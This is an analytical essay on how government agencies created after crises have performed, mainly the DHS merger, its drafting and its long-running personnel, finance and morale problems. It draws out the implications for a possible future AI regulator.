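# How agencies built in haste after crises have performed, and what that implies for AI

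## What counts as an agency built in haste, and how its performance is judged

Governments often respond to a disaster by creating a new organization. About ten weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over security at US airports, and a year later it created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The financial crisis of 2008, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the COVID-19 pandemic also led to new organizations. An agency built in haste is a public or industry body set up or reorganized because of a crisis, within about two years of it.

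The record of agencies built in haste is now relevant to proposals for a US agency to regulate AI. Kelly recounts in *Paths to an AI Agency*, a student project on the origins of thirteen US agencies, that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested such an agency at a Senate hearing in 2023 and that senators put forward plans of their own. If Congress acted on one of these proposals after a warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but not catastrophic, the new agency would probably count as built in haste.

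The time limit in that definition is easy to apply, but the causal part is harder because a crisis often speeds up a change that was already under way. In May 2010, weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling. Yet the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010) lists reforms of the same agency going back to January 2009, including new ethics standards. Kelly found that elsewhere, too, a crisis often precedes an agency's founding, but in many cases a long political movement precedes the crisis.

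### Four forms

DHS is the main example of a merger. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 22 agencies with an estimated 170,000 employees in the planned department. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) later put the number who moved at about 180,000. A merger gives the new body inherited capacity, meaning its predecessors' trained staff, laboratories, data and routines. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which ministers founded during the pandemic, took over the Colindale laboratories in north London, which had operated throughout the emergency, according to the UK government's *Dr Jenny Harries marks official launch of UK Health Security Agency*. A merger also brings legacy missions, the older tasks that the law still requires of the units that move. GAO noted that DHS would have to oversee activities outside homeland security.

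For TSA, lawmakers instead asked for a new workforce. Its founding law called for an agency larger than the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Border Patrol combined and, by TSA's account, allowed one year to get all of it running. The first federal screeners started work at Baltimore/Washington airport (BWI) in April 2002, according to WTOP's *TSA is 20 years old, and BWI Marshall plays a big role* (2022). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, also started with a new workforce, but a tiny one of four board members and four staff. Its acting general counsel in those first months recalled that it had no printer paper, in the SEC Historical Society's *The 'To Do List' was the statute*.

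A split divides one agency into several. MMS leased offshore tracts to oil companies, policed the safety of their rigs and collected the government's revenue from oil, gas, coal and other resources, about $13 billion a year. Salazar called these "three distinct and conflicting missions". MMS is a clear example of mission confusion, which is uncertainty inside an agency about which of its tasks comes first. An official who delays a well on safety grounds also delays the revenue from it. Salazar's order gave each task to a separate organization, so each had a narrower mandate (the tasks and powers that a law or order gives an agency) than MMS had.

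The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a self-regulatory body, meaning that the industry founded it and pays for it to set and check standards for its own members. No law established it. At a public meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's reactor regulator, INPO's chairman William Lee traced the idea to April and May 1979, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant (transcript in *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). By 17 August, industry representatives were meeting the regulator's staff about it, according to an attendance list (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). The utilities incorporated INPO before the president's commission on the accident published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

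Inspectors on an industry's payroll raise the worry of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. But government inspectors can be captured too, for example if one passes a faulty valve because he hopes for a job with the company that owns it.

Some agencies are founded through a mix of these forms. To create UKHSA, ministers abolished Public Health England and split its health protection work from the rest. They then merged that work with the NHS Test and Trace service and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, as the Institute for Government's *UK Health Security Agency* explains.

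The table gives the dates of these cases and several others. The United States created NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a military research funder, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. The Treasury's Office of Financial Stability ran the bank rescue of 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and the Office of Financial Research.

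| Body | Crisis | Law or order | Opening | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and ARPA | Sputnik, 1957 | 1958 | 1958 | Under 12 |
| INPO | Three Mile Island, 1979 | No law; idea from April–May 1979 | First evaluation teams in place by 11 March 1980 | 10 to 11 |
| TSA | 11 September 2001 | 19 November 2001 | April 2002 (first federal screeners) | 5 |
| PCAOB | Accounting scandals, 2001–2002 | 30 July 2002 | 6 January 2003 | 5 |
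| DHS | 11 September 2001 | 25 November 2002 | 24 January 2003; most agencies joined on 1 March 2003 | 2; 3 |
| Office of Financial Stability | Financial crisis, 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008 (first payments) | Under 1 |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council and Office of Financial Research | Financial crisis, 2008 | 2010 | 2010 (council) | Under 12 |
| Successors to MMS | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 19 May 2010 | 1 October 2010 (revenue office); 1 October 2011 (two offshore bureaus) | 4; 16 |
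| UKHSA | COVID-19, 2020 | 18 August 2020 (announcement) | 1 April 2021; fully operational 1 October 2021 | 7; 13 |

The last column depends heavily on what counts as an opening. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Homeland Security Act 2002* dates the law to 25 November 2002 and quotes an official history that says DHS opened on 1 March 2003. The Department of Homeland Security's *Department Celebrates Five Years* says the department became operational on 24 January 2003, before most of its component agencies had joined. For MMS, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS* (2011) gives one start date for the revenue office and another, a year later, for the two bureaus that took over leasing and safety. UKHSA has three candidate dates. The UK government's *The future of public health* (2020) records the announcement of its forerunner,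 UKHSA was formally established seven months later, and the UK Health Security Agency (2021) declared itself fully operational six months after that.

An early opening is also weak evidence of readiness. President Bush signed the law behind the PCAOB on 30 July 2002, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Our History*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, named the first board on 25 October by a divided vote, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002). The board opened in January 2003, but the SEC did not certify that the board could do its job until 25 April, almost nine months after the signing. The Office of Financial Stability moved faster than any other body in the table. Within 25 days of the law, the Treasury had bought $115 billion of shares in eight banks. Yet in December, GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*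 (2008) still recommended faster hiring and the completion of a system of internal controls.

### Measures of performance

Outputs are the easiest thing to count. The PCAOB reviewed 4,000 audits and carried out 700 inspections in its first five years, according to CFO's *How old are ye, PCAOB* (2008), and its staff grew from eight to 477. These figures show that the board was busy, but not whether company accounts became more reliable. An agency under pressure to show results can also raise its number of inspections by making each one less thorough.

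Outcomes, such as fewer accidents, attacks, bank failures or deaths, are closer to what the public wants. When the outcome is rare, evaluators need a substitute measure. For airport security, they can use covert tests, in which undercover government testers try to get a forbidden item past screening. For nuclear power, they can use the rate of ordinary workplace accidents, which Reliabilityweb charts for US plants from 1997 to 2010. A substitute is only as good as its link to the disaster. For example, a plant could have few worker injuries and still be badly prepared for a reactor emergency.

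An agency's cost includes more than its budget. Reorganization cost is the money and staff time spent, and the output lost, in changing an organization's structure, and much of it never appears as a line in the accounts. Headline sums can also overstate the cost. Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the rescue fund that the Office of Financial Stability ran, but the money bought assets, some of which the government could later sell. INPO, by contrast, started 1980 with a budget of $11 million.

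Staff surveys, in which employees rate their managers and working conditions, can reveal trouble inside a merged agency well before outcomes do. But they measure morale, and unhappy staff may still do good work.

Audits carry more authority, but they cover less than an agency's overall performance, which readers often overlook. GAO keeps a High-Risk List of the federal activities most exposed to waste, failure or mismanagement. It added the creation of DHS in January 2003, before most of the department's agencies had joined. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* cites the size of the undertaking, the agencies' existing problems, and the grave consequences of failure. The listing was a forecast of difficulty, made when there was hardly any performance to assess. GAO also describes the designation as a way to draw attention to programs that need broad reform. Financial audits are limited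 in a different way. When the UK's National Audit Office criticized UKHSA's accounts in January 2023, it was assessing the agency's control over money, not its handling of infections.

Survival is the crudest measure of an agency's performance. The Department of the Treasury's *About OFS* explains that the Office of Financial Stability lost its power to make new commitments in 2010 and went on to wind down the program. For an emergency fund, winding down is closer to success than to failure. MMS, by contrast, lasted 28 years while its missions remained in conflict.

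All of these measures take time to accumulate. In *Why Who Does What Matters*, Hyman and Kovacic judge an agency's design before results exist, using seven criteria: policy coherence, credibility, capacity, resilience, internal cohesion, effects on neighbouring regulators, and politics. They apply these to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another product of the Dodd-Frank Act, which took over matters that seven agencies had handled. The criteria help explain why a design might fail but cannot establish that it did.

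### Why judgement is hard

The effect of an agency is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the government not created it, or created it differently. Nobody can observe that alternative, called the counterfactual. Within sixty days of the TARP law, GAO proposed to track interest rate spreads, mortgage rates, new mortgages and foreclosures, but warned that it would be difficult to evaluate the program separately. While the Treasury was buying bank shares, the Federal Reserve was supporting the market for short-term company debt, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was guaranteeing bank debt, and foreign governments were taking their own measures. If spreads then narrowed, any of these actions could have been the cause.

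Rare disasters make the problem worse, because there are so few outcomes to count. The United States has had no repeat of 9/11, which is consistent with a good agency but also with a threat that was smaller than people feared. Suppose that the chance of another such attack was 5 percent a year without the agency, independently from year to year, and that a good agency would halve it. The probability of twenty years without an attack would be about 60 percent with the good agency and 36 percent with a useless one, so that record is less than twice as likely with the good agency. If the chance was 1 percent a year, a useless agency would have the same record about 82 percent of the time. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence, either about the size of the threat or about how the agency performs in tests.

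The same caution applies to INPO. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding, and quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission crediting it with today's high levels of safety. His opinion deserves some weight, since his staff inspect the same plants. But the government also regulated the plants throughout that period, so the absence of accidents doesn't show how much credit each deserves.

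The choice of cases can also bias the evidence toward failures, because a public failure produces hearings, audits and books, while an agency that quietly prevents trouble gives researchers little to write about. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, observe that researchers had mostly picked their case studies for AI regulation by intuition. They instead searched across US federal agencies, using measures such as the share of staff with doctorates and the size of fines against large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, followed by the Federal Reserve and the SEC. Their method identifies agencies that resemble a possible AI regulator, and they state explicitly that a high score is not an endorsement. They also tried to measure how much each agency concentrates on risks of low probability and high consequence, but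 discarded the data because the results were not valid.

The agencies in the table are also famous, so even if most of them had performed badly, that would not show that most agencies built in haste do.

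## How a law written under pressure shapes the new agency

Some of the gaps that DHS had to repair years later date from the spring of 2002, when five White House aides designed the department in a few weeks. The origins of the Homeland Security Act, which created the department, are unusually well documented because researchers later interviewed several of the drafters.

### From a coordinating office to a secret plan

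President George W. Bush at first wanted an office rather than a department, and on 8 October 2001 he set up the Office of Homeland Security inside the White House by executive order. He chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. *Legislating Civil Service Reform* (Brook, King and colleagues, 2006) explains that Ridge had no formal authority over many of the agencies he was supposed to coordinate, and no control of their budgets. He was also a presidential adviser whom the Senate had not confirmed, and by long custom such advisers rarely testify to Congress. This caused constant friction, because members of Congress wanted one person to answer for the government's efforts.

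Three days after the order, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter introduced a bill for a full department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003). Lieberman introduced a larger version on 2 May 2002. The White House resisted, while Ridge's staff worked on a smaller plan to combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Immigration and Naturalization Service into a border agency. They showed drafts to the departments that would lose these agencies and tried to reach a consensus. When the plan came before the president, the cabinet secretaries "almost went into revolt", Bruce Lawlor of Ridge's staff recalled, and the plan was dropped.

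The White House then stopped consulting, and Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, had five aides, known as the G-5, design a department in the President's Emergency Operations Center. Cabinet secretaries, agency heads and congressional leaders did not know about the plan. Joel Kaplan, one of the five, told Brook and colleagues that the reorganization had to happen all at once, or opponents would have picked it apart.

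In *The Homeland Security Hash*, Light describes how the G-5 chose the agencies. They started with eight from the Senate bill and searched the federal organization manual for more. They considered the FBI, the National Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration. Richard Falkenrath, one of the five, wanted a research laboratory, so he called a friend to ask which one might fit. The friend suggested Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear research laboratory, and the call ended. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more on bioterrorism, so the group added a fourth division, for science and technology, to the three it had planned.

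Drafting the plan for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in secret kept opponents from attacking it, but also kept outsiders from correcting its mistakes. When Falkenrath, one of the drafters, first met congressional staff, each of them raised something the group had not thought of. The plan had no policy planning staff, which most cabinet departments have, and no chief intelligence officer. DHS did not get either until 2005.

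Outsiders doubted the proposal from the start. Government Executive's *Failure Foretold* (2005) recalls that one of the magazine's writers called it "almost certainly doomed to fail" four days after Bush announced it. Light (2002), in *Assessing the Department of Homeland Security*, told Congress that, as a rule of thumb, a merger should combine only agencies that share at least half of their mission. The Customs Service, the immigration service, the Border Patrol and TSA met that standard. The Coast Guard did not, since it estimated that only 25 percent of its duties involved homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had become a strong performer in the 1990s by dropping civil defense to concentrate on natural disasters. Light thought the case for a department "compelling", but he wanted a smaller one built around border security.

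### Thirty-eight pages

Bush announced the Department of Homeland Security on 6 June 2002, before anyone had written a bill. The G-5, the White House group drafting it, expected about four weeks for the work. But Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, wanted a vote before the August recess and asked for the text in five days. On 18 June the White House sent Congress a 38-page bill. Falkenrath later praised its brevity as an old-fashioned way to legislate, in which the law would create a department, give all its powers to the secretary and let him write the rules.

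The section on staff shows what can go wrong with this method. Its main clause, only 68 words long, let the secretary and the government's personnel director create a "flexible, contemporary" personnel system "notwithstanding" the existing civil service law, known as Title 5. Falkenrath admitted the drafters did not know everything they were setting aside. Title 5 also protects whistleblowers, and within two days the unions were telling the press that the president wanted to end that protection. Falkenrath said nobody had intended to end it.

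The House passed its version on 26 July by 295 votes to 132, after Republican leaders had sent the bill to many committees at once. The Senate took up the bill on twelve days in September and then stalled, mainly over the personnel clause. In November two Democratic senators lost their seats after campaigns in which the dispute was prominent. Congress then passed a compromise, and Bush signed it on 25 November. An urgent bill can also carry unrelated measures. This one moved the federal firearms bureau from the Treasury to the Justice Department and allowed airline pilots to carry guns (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

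Brook and colleagues conclude that secrecy and general language worked well for drafting and passing the law. They caused problems later, when opponents fought over the details in lawsuits and rulemaking.

### Perrow's case for coordination

*The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow 2006) compares three ways to organize homeland security, two of which did not require a new department. Under White House coordination, an adviser with a small staff directs the existing agencies on the president's behalf, as Ridge was supposed to do. A statutory coordinator also works in the White House, but Congress defines the job by law and so shares control of it. The Gilmore Commission, a federal advisory panel, had recommended this in December 2000. A full department gives Congress the most influence, because Congress writes its mandate and sets its budget, and the Senate confirms its head.

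Perrow thought White House coordination was the most promising of these. He believed the main failure before 9/11 was that agencies did not share what they knew. Central orders can fix that in a small organization whose staff do similar work, but border inspectors, disaster planners and intelligence analysts need different skills, and no headquarters can direct all of them in detail. They need clear priorities from above and someone who checks that information is shared. An adviser with the president's full support could provide both quickly, without moving any offices. For example, the adviser could insist that the FBI and the CIA exchange staff, and threaten budgets or jobs if they refused. The Clinton administration had ordered such exchanges, but nobody followed up. The secretary of DHS would have less power to insist, because both agencies stayed outside the department.

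The government had just tried White House coordination for eight months and achieved little, but Perrow blames the president's lack of interest. Ridge complained that he had to clear everything with the chief of staff, and in October 2001 the White House budget office cut an emergency FBI request for counterterrorism money from $1.5 billion to $531 million. Perrow also cites Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, who believed that skilled White House leadership could have made the agencies work together, as it had in the Clinton years.

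Clarke may well be right, but an arrangement that works only while the president keeps pushing is fragile, because presidents turn to other things as a crisis fades. A department's legal powers last longer than one president's interest. Perrow's evidence against the department Congress created is stronger than his evidence for his alternative.

### Why the president asked for so much

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) tries to explain why Bush dropped his opposition to a department and why he then proposed one larger than any rival plan. It argues that he dropped his opposition because he did not want to lose a major legislative battle. Other accounts agree. Perrow reports that Clarke thought the White House expected Congress to create an unmanageable department anyway and did not want the law to bear the name of Lieberman, who had been the Democratic candidate for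 vice president in 2000.

Fear of losing would explain a bill much like Lieberman's, but not one with 22 agencies. For the size, Cohen and colleagues offer a more controversial argument, which runs as follows:

1. Many of the agencies had legacy missions in domestic regulation, such as preventing oil spills. An administration that wanted less of this work would pay a political price for cutting it openly.
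2. A move to DHS put these agencies under a secretary whom the public would judge mainly on terrorism.
3. The agencies received new security duties, but the president promised that the reorganization would not increase total spending.
4. The staff and equipment for the new duties therefore had to come from the legacy missions, although nobody had repealed a law or defended a cut in public.

The authors add that homeland security itself suffered, because the merger also disrupted agencies that did security work.

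*Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) describes how legislators hostile to the firearms bureau pressed it to take on more criminal investigations without giving it the resources to match. The share of licensed gun dealers it inspected fell from 54.7 percent in 1969 to 4.8 percent in 1998.

Cohen and colleagues argue that one aim of creating DHS was to weaken the legacy missions of the agencies it absorbed. The White House pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had warned of the risks to security. Legislators and agency staff understood at the time that the merger threatened legacy missions. The merger also came with a promise of no extra spending, and the White House was willing to consider adding even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they think makes little sense unless weakening those missions was an aim. They concede that historians will have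 to settle how far the president and his advisers planned this.

The interviews with the drafters suggest that they were more likely improvising than carrying out a plan to weaken environmental rules. They were told to consider everything, had little time and no expert advice, and chose a laboratory by asking a friend. The spending promise also has a more ordinary explanation, since Light reports that Congress expected to save money by ending duplicated work.

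The evidence for a different ulterior motive is more direct. *The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security*, a conference paper, argues that the White House took over the Democrats' plan to win votes in 2002 and to weaken the federal unions. Lawlor said openly that the G-5 saw the bill as an opportunity to change the civil service. If that was an aim, a bigger department would have been attractive because it would put more employees under the new rules.

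### The Coast Guard before and after 2003

The Coast Guard is the best test of whether legacy missions lost resources. It was the largest agency in the merger, and besides guarding ports, it rescues boaters, inspects ships, polices fishing and responds to oil spills. In the two years before 9/11, its boats, ships and aircraft spent 62 percent of their operating hours on work other than homeland security.

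Cuéllar reports that the hours the Coast Guard spent on protecting fish and other marine life then fell by a third, those on marine safety by 43 percent and those on environmental protection by 64 percent. These figures compare the year from April 2002 to March 2003 with an earlier period. The Coast Guard joined DHS only in March 2003, when the decline was almost complete, so the merger can't have caused it. The more likely cause is the port security work that the Coast Guard took on within days of the September 11 attacks.

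Spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Cuéllar writes that here too the first cuts came early in the Bush administration and that the move to DHS made them lasting.

His count of new regulations is more informative. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 a year in Bush's first two years and about 2 a year inside DHS. Two thirds of that decline came before the move. Major rules, those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, fell only after the move. The Coast Guard had issued about one a year under both presidents, then issued none in its first four years in DHS. If the old rate had continued, with each rule independent of the others, the chance of such a gap would have been about 2 percent, so something probably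 did change around 2003. However, when the Coast Guard postponed a major oil spill rule, its officials blamed their counterterrorism workload, which they would have had in any department.

Other numbers need more caution. Cuéllar cites a 1,200 percent rise in the Coast Guard's security hours by 2005. The 62 percent figure implies that security already took up 38 percent of its hours before 9/11, so a thirteenfold rise would have required almost five times the total hours its whole fleet had worked. The two figures must define security differently. Similarly, Cuéllar says the share of DHS resources going to missions other than security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006, while Light, writing in 2007, put it at 35 percent of the budget, so the trend depends on who classifies the programs.

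The Coast Guard later reported small increases in non-security hours, and its officials claimed to have met some of their goals. One of those goals concerned the share of fishermen who obey the rules. But the Coast Guard measured this only on the boats it boarded, so the result could improve while compliance elsewhere got worse.

The data support the mechanism that Cohen and colleagues describe, in which new duties without enough new money take resources from the old ones. They offer much weaker support for the idea that the merger itself was responsible. They also don't show the president's motive, because Lieberman's bill and the failed border plan had also included the Coast Guard.

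### Bargaining with opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe has a general theory of why legislatures create agencies that work badly. An agency's supporters rarely have enough votes to pass their bill alone, so they bargain with opponents who would prefer a weak agency or none. The opponents ask for divided authority, extra procedures and narrow powers. The supporters add restrictions of their own, because the other side may win the next election and control the agency. Each demand makes sense for the group that makes it, but nobody would choose the resulting design for effectiveness.

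Parts of the Homeland Security Act fit this theory. Legislators who feared for the Coast Guard's older missions could not keep the service out of DHS, although a House committee voted to do so. They settled for language that protected those missions. The same act gave the secretary broad power to shift resources. The White House wanted to move the Agriculture Department's entire animal and plant inspection service into DHS, but after resistance it took only the inspectors.

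But compromise explains only part of the result. The Congressional Research Service judged that Bush largely got what he wanted, and the unions were trying to protect their members, not to weaken border security. The missing planning staff and the long list of agencies came from the department's sponsors. Cohen and colleagues explain this better than Moe does, because in their account the sponsor himself had aims that conflicted with the agency's stated purpose.

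Reorganization in a time of danger can also strengthen older missions. In *"Securing" the Nation*, Cuéllar uses the Federal Security Agency, created in 1939, to argue that Moe's emphasis on built-in failure is too narrow. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to move the Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health was a low priority. He put it in the new agency alongside social security and education, and presented domestic programs as part of the nation's defense. Like Bush, he mixed security with domestic work, but he wanted the domestic programs to grow. Roosevelt's agency grew steadily and became the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953.

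### Whether the law could have waited

The best defense of laws like the Homeland Security Act is that Congress might never pass them in calmer times. In *Civil Service Reform as National Security*, Brook and King draw on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of policy change. In normal times, the specialists and interest groups around an issue can block all but small changes. A shock brings in new people and weakens their control, and large changes follow quickly.

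In February 2001, before the 9/11 attacks, the Hart-Rudman Commission recommended a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine FEMA, the Border Patrol, the Coast Guard and the Customs Service. The core of DHS was therefore planned before the attacks, but Congress had not created the agency when they came. Even after the attacks, when Ridge's staff consulted the cabinet about the border plan, the cabinet blocked it. This is good evidence that the G-5 had a practical reason for secrecy.

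The claim that speed was necessary is harder to defend. More than thirteen months passed between Lieberman's first bill and Bush's signature, and political support for a department lasted throughout. The White House spent most of the first eight months opposing the idea, then wrote the bill in less than two weeks to suit the congressional calendar. It could have spent that winter testing a design with people who knew the agencies.

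A bad first draft matters less if Congress can easily revise it. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* warns that hasty institutional changes tend to last for many years. Light, by contrast, told Congress in 2002 that he could not find one reorganization in seventy years that had escaped later changes. The history of DHS partly supports both views. It gained its planning staff, and Congress later restored some of FEMA's independence. But in 2007 even Cuéllar, a strong critic of the merger, advised against undoing it, because breaking up the department would repeat the costs of reorganization. The choice of agencies to merge, which the G-5 made in a few weeks, was much harder to correct than a missing office.

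## The cost of merging existing agencies into one department

The law that created DHS put 22 agencies under one secretary but did not combine their systems. Each agency brought its own payroll arrangements, accounts, purchasing rules, computer networks and personnel records, along with managers who were used to controlling them. DHS headquarters has tried for more than twenty years to give the agencies common systems, but many have preferred to keep their own.

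To send trained staff from several components to a disaster, DHS headquarters must find out who holds the right certificates, but the components kept their training records in nine separate systems. Seven systems handled personnel actions such as appointments, so staff typed the same data more than once. Some systems were slow to register departures, which raised the risk that former employees would still have working badges or passwords. In a September 2025 audit, GAO concluded that DHS "still struggles with the legacy of merging 22 disparate organizations".

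### Two decades of work on personnel systems

DHS began consolidating its human resources systems in 2003. By 2010 it had made little progress, partly because its component agencies were not committed to the project. The deputy secretary then banned the agencies from buying or improving such systems without headquarters' approval. In 2011 DHS set 15 goals, divided them into 77 projects, and planned to finish most of the work by June 2015.

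By November 2015, DHS had met one goal, creating a procedure for deciding which projects to pursue. GAO reported in 2016 that the steering committee in charge had met only once in almost two years, while schedules were slipping. By 2020, when DHS dropped the whole set of goals, it had also met those for tracking performance measures and setting up working groups across its components. All three goals concerned how to manage the work. The 12 goals that DHS missed included the ones that would have replaced duplicate systems, such as creating a single hiring process.

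DHS adopted five new goals in October 2020, partly met two of them, and stopped pursuing all five around 2022. It then drafted two more, which it had not finalized by April 2025. By GAO's count, nine of the 15 goals from 2011 were readily measurable, but neither of the two draft goals is.

DHS's attempts to combine its training records show why components resist shared systems. DHS bought one product to replace the nine systems, but stopped developing it in 2017 before adding all the planned functions. In November 2022 it launched another, DHSLearning, which only headquarters and three of the nine components used. Six months later the vendor's old hardware failed. The vendor had not configured its backups properly, so DHS lost data and shut the system down in June 2023. The Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, a small component, then had to build its own system without enough staff.

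After an experience like that, a component has good reason to rely on itself. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service are each working on their own complete personnel system. That may make sense for each agency, but it preserves the duplication that DHS set out to remove. In September 2024 the department was still using more than 80 human resources systems and tools. Officials estimated 89 but had not checked the figure.

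The Agriculture Department's National Finance Center runs DHS's payroll on a mainframe that uses COBOL, a programming language introduced in 1959. A 2023 DHS study recommended switching to a commercial provider, but DHS stayed with the center, which was planning to buy a modern commercial system itself. By March 2025, the center had put that plan on hold.

GAO estimates that DHS committed at least $262 million to this effort between 2005 and 2023. Almost half of that, $125 million, came before the 2011 goals. The true total is uncertain because officials could not tell GAO in 2016 how much they had spent, and more than half of the projects still lacked complete cost data in 2024.

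The known sum averages about $14 million a year, which is tiny beside the department's annual budget of about $60 billion. Lost staff time probably costs more. If separate systems wasted one hour a month for each of the department's 260,000 employees, the department would lose about 3.1 million hours a year, or the work of 1,500 full-time staff. Nobody has measured the actual loss, and it would not appear in any budget for the merger.

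Some of the trouble would have occurred without a merger. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system, then began a fourth attempt that an outside institute expected to cost $49.8 billion over its lifetime. The National Finance Center serves about 156 agencies, so the merger doesn't explain its old mainframe either. The merger added to the trouble by putting many duplicate systems in one department, under a headquarters too weak to make the components give them up.

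DHS has finished some of the work. In March 2025 it completed the move to a new system for recording working hours. But in April 2026 GAO still listed all ten recommendations from its 2025 audit as open.

### Clean accounts and weak controls

The department's accounts look much better than its personnel systems. According to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), auditors gave DHS a clean opinion on its financial statements every year from 2013 to 2024, meaning they found that the published figures fairly presented the department's finances. The Defense Department, itself the product of a 1940s merger, has never received a clean opinion.

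In the same twelve years, DHS never received a clean opinion on its internal controls, the routine checks that prevent and catch errors. For example, a supervisor should review accounting entries, and a clerk should not be able to open records unrelated to their job. A department with weak controls can still publish correct totals if its staff find and fix the mistakes by hand, but this takes a lot of work and they may miss some.

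Old and separate systems are a large part of the problem. FEMA uses six systems for its finances and purchasing. Tests of the Coast Guard's new system revealed serious faults. ICE had not yet estimated what a replacement would cost. DHS has postponed its target for a clean audit opinion on its controls to 2028, 25 years after the department opened. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2024) found that DHS had no comprehensive strategy for fixing these problems.

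### Twenty-three years on the High-Risk List

GAO's original listing covered the department's whole transformation. In 2007 and 2009 GAO found that DHS had made more progress on its missions than on its management. In 2013 GAO credited the department with "considerable progress" in joining its original agencies and narrowed the listing to four management functions: acquisition, information technology, finance and human resources. In 2023 GAO narrowed the listing again, to information technology and finance.

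The shrinking scope is good evidence of improvement, but progress has slowed. In 2019, DHS met three of GAO's five criteria for removing an area from the list, according to HSToday's *Important Progress Made, But More Work Needed to Strengthen DHS Management*: committed leaders, an action plan, and monitoring. It met the same three in 2025. It only partly met the other two, the capacity to do the work and demonstrated results. This matches the history of the personnel systems, where DHS produced plans more easily than working products.

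GAO also tracks 14 outcomes in information technology and finance. DHS had achieved seven by September 2024, including five of the six for information technology, so most of the remaining work is in finance. Areas that GAO has removed from the listing can still have problems. It removed human resources in 2023, and two years later it found that the project to consolidate personnel systems had no approved goals.

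The number of GAO recommendations that DHS has yet to carry out is less informative, because it rises when GAO audits more programs, even if DHS is performing no worse. GAO counted 459 in March 2025 and 448 two months later, according to its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). The total had risen to 507 by 20 July 2026, according to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The 2026 document also gives a fairer measure, the share of recommendations that agencies carry out. That share was 86 percent for DHS, compared with 77 percent across the government for recommendations made five years earlier.

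### Morale

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ranks federal agencies by how satisfied and engaged their employees are. DHS came last among large agencies every year from 2012 to 2021, according to Federal News Network's *At DHS, job satisfaction is improving*. It scored 46.8 out of 100 in 2013, according to Security Magazine's *DHS Ranks Last in Job Satisfaction Among Large Federal Agencies* (2013). In the Partnership's *2024 Best Places to Work in the Federal Government Rankings* (2025), its score had risen to 65.1 and it ranked 14th of 18, ahead of the State and Justice Departments.

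Differences between DHS's components make it doubtful that the merger caused the department's low job satisfaction. In the government's 2011 survey, satisfaction at DHS was 4.5 percentage points below the rest of the government, and GAO found that TSA accounted for a significant part of the gap. TSA was 11 points below the federal average while CBP was above it, according to FCW's *DHS' low morale becomes congressional matter* (2012). TSA was less than two years old when it joined DHS, so it had little settled culture for a merger to disrupt. Its screeners might have been just as unhappy if it had stayed in the Transportation Department.

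If merging lowered morale, the effect should be strongest where DHS mixed staff from different agencies most thoroughly. The Coast Guard moved into the department intact, while ICE and CBP each combined parts of the old customs and immigration services. Federal News Network reported that the Coast Guard scored 76.6 and ICE 54.7 in 2023, which fits this prediction. But CBP's good result in 2011 does not fit, and neither does TSA's poor result, because TSA also moved intact.

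Nobody can say exactly how much of the problem is older than DHS, because the Partnership's index began in 2003, the year the department opened. The gap in job satisfaction between DHS and the rest of the government narrowed from 8 percent in 2006 to 4 percent in 2011, as one would expect if the disruption of the merger was fading. Morale then fell every year until at least 2014, more than a decade after the merger, so something else was probably contributing by then.

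Studies of the causes mostly point to ordinary management. GAO told Congress in 2012 that DHS had analyzed a 2008 survey and found that the main influences on satisfaction were the department's mission, the effectiveness of senior leaders and support from supervisors. GAO's *DHS Employee Morale* (2021) found that constructive conversations about performance had the strongest link to engagement, and that the main influences on engagement were the same at DHS as elsewhere in the government. The merger could still have made these things worse, for example by leaving managers less time for their staff, but DHS could improve them without changing its structure.

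### Pay and bargaining rights

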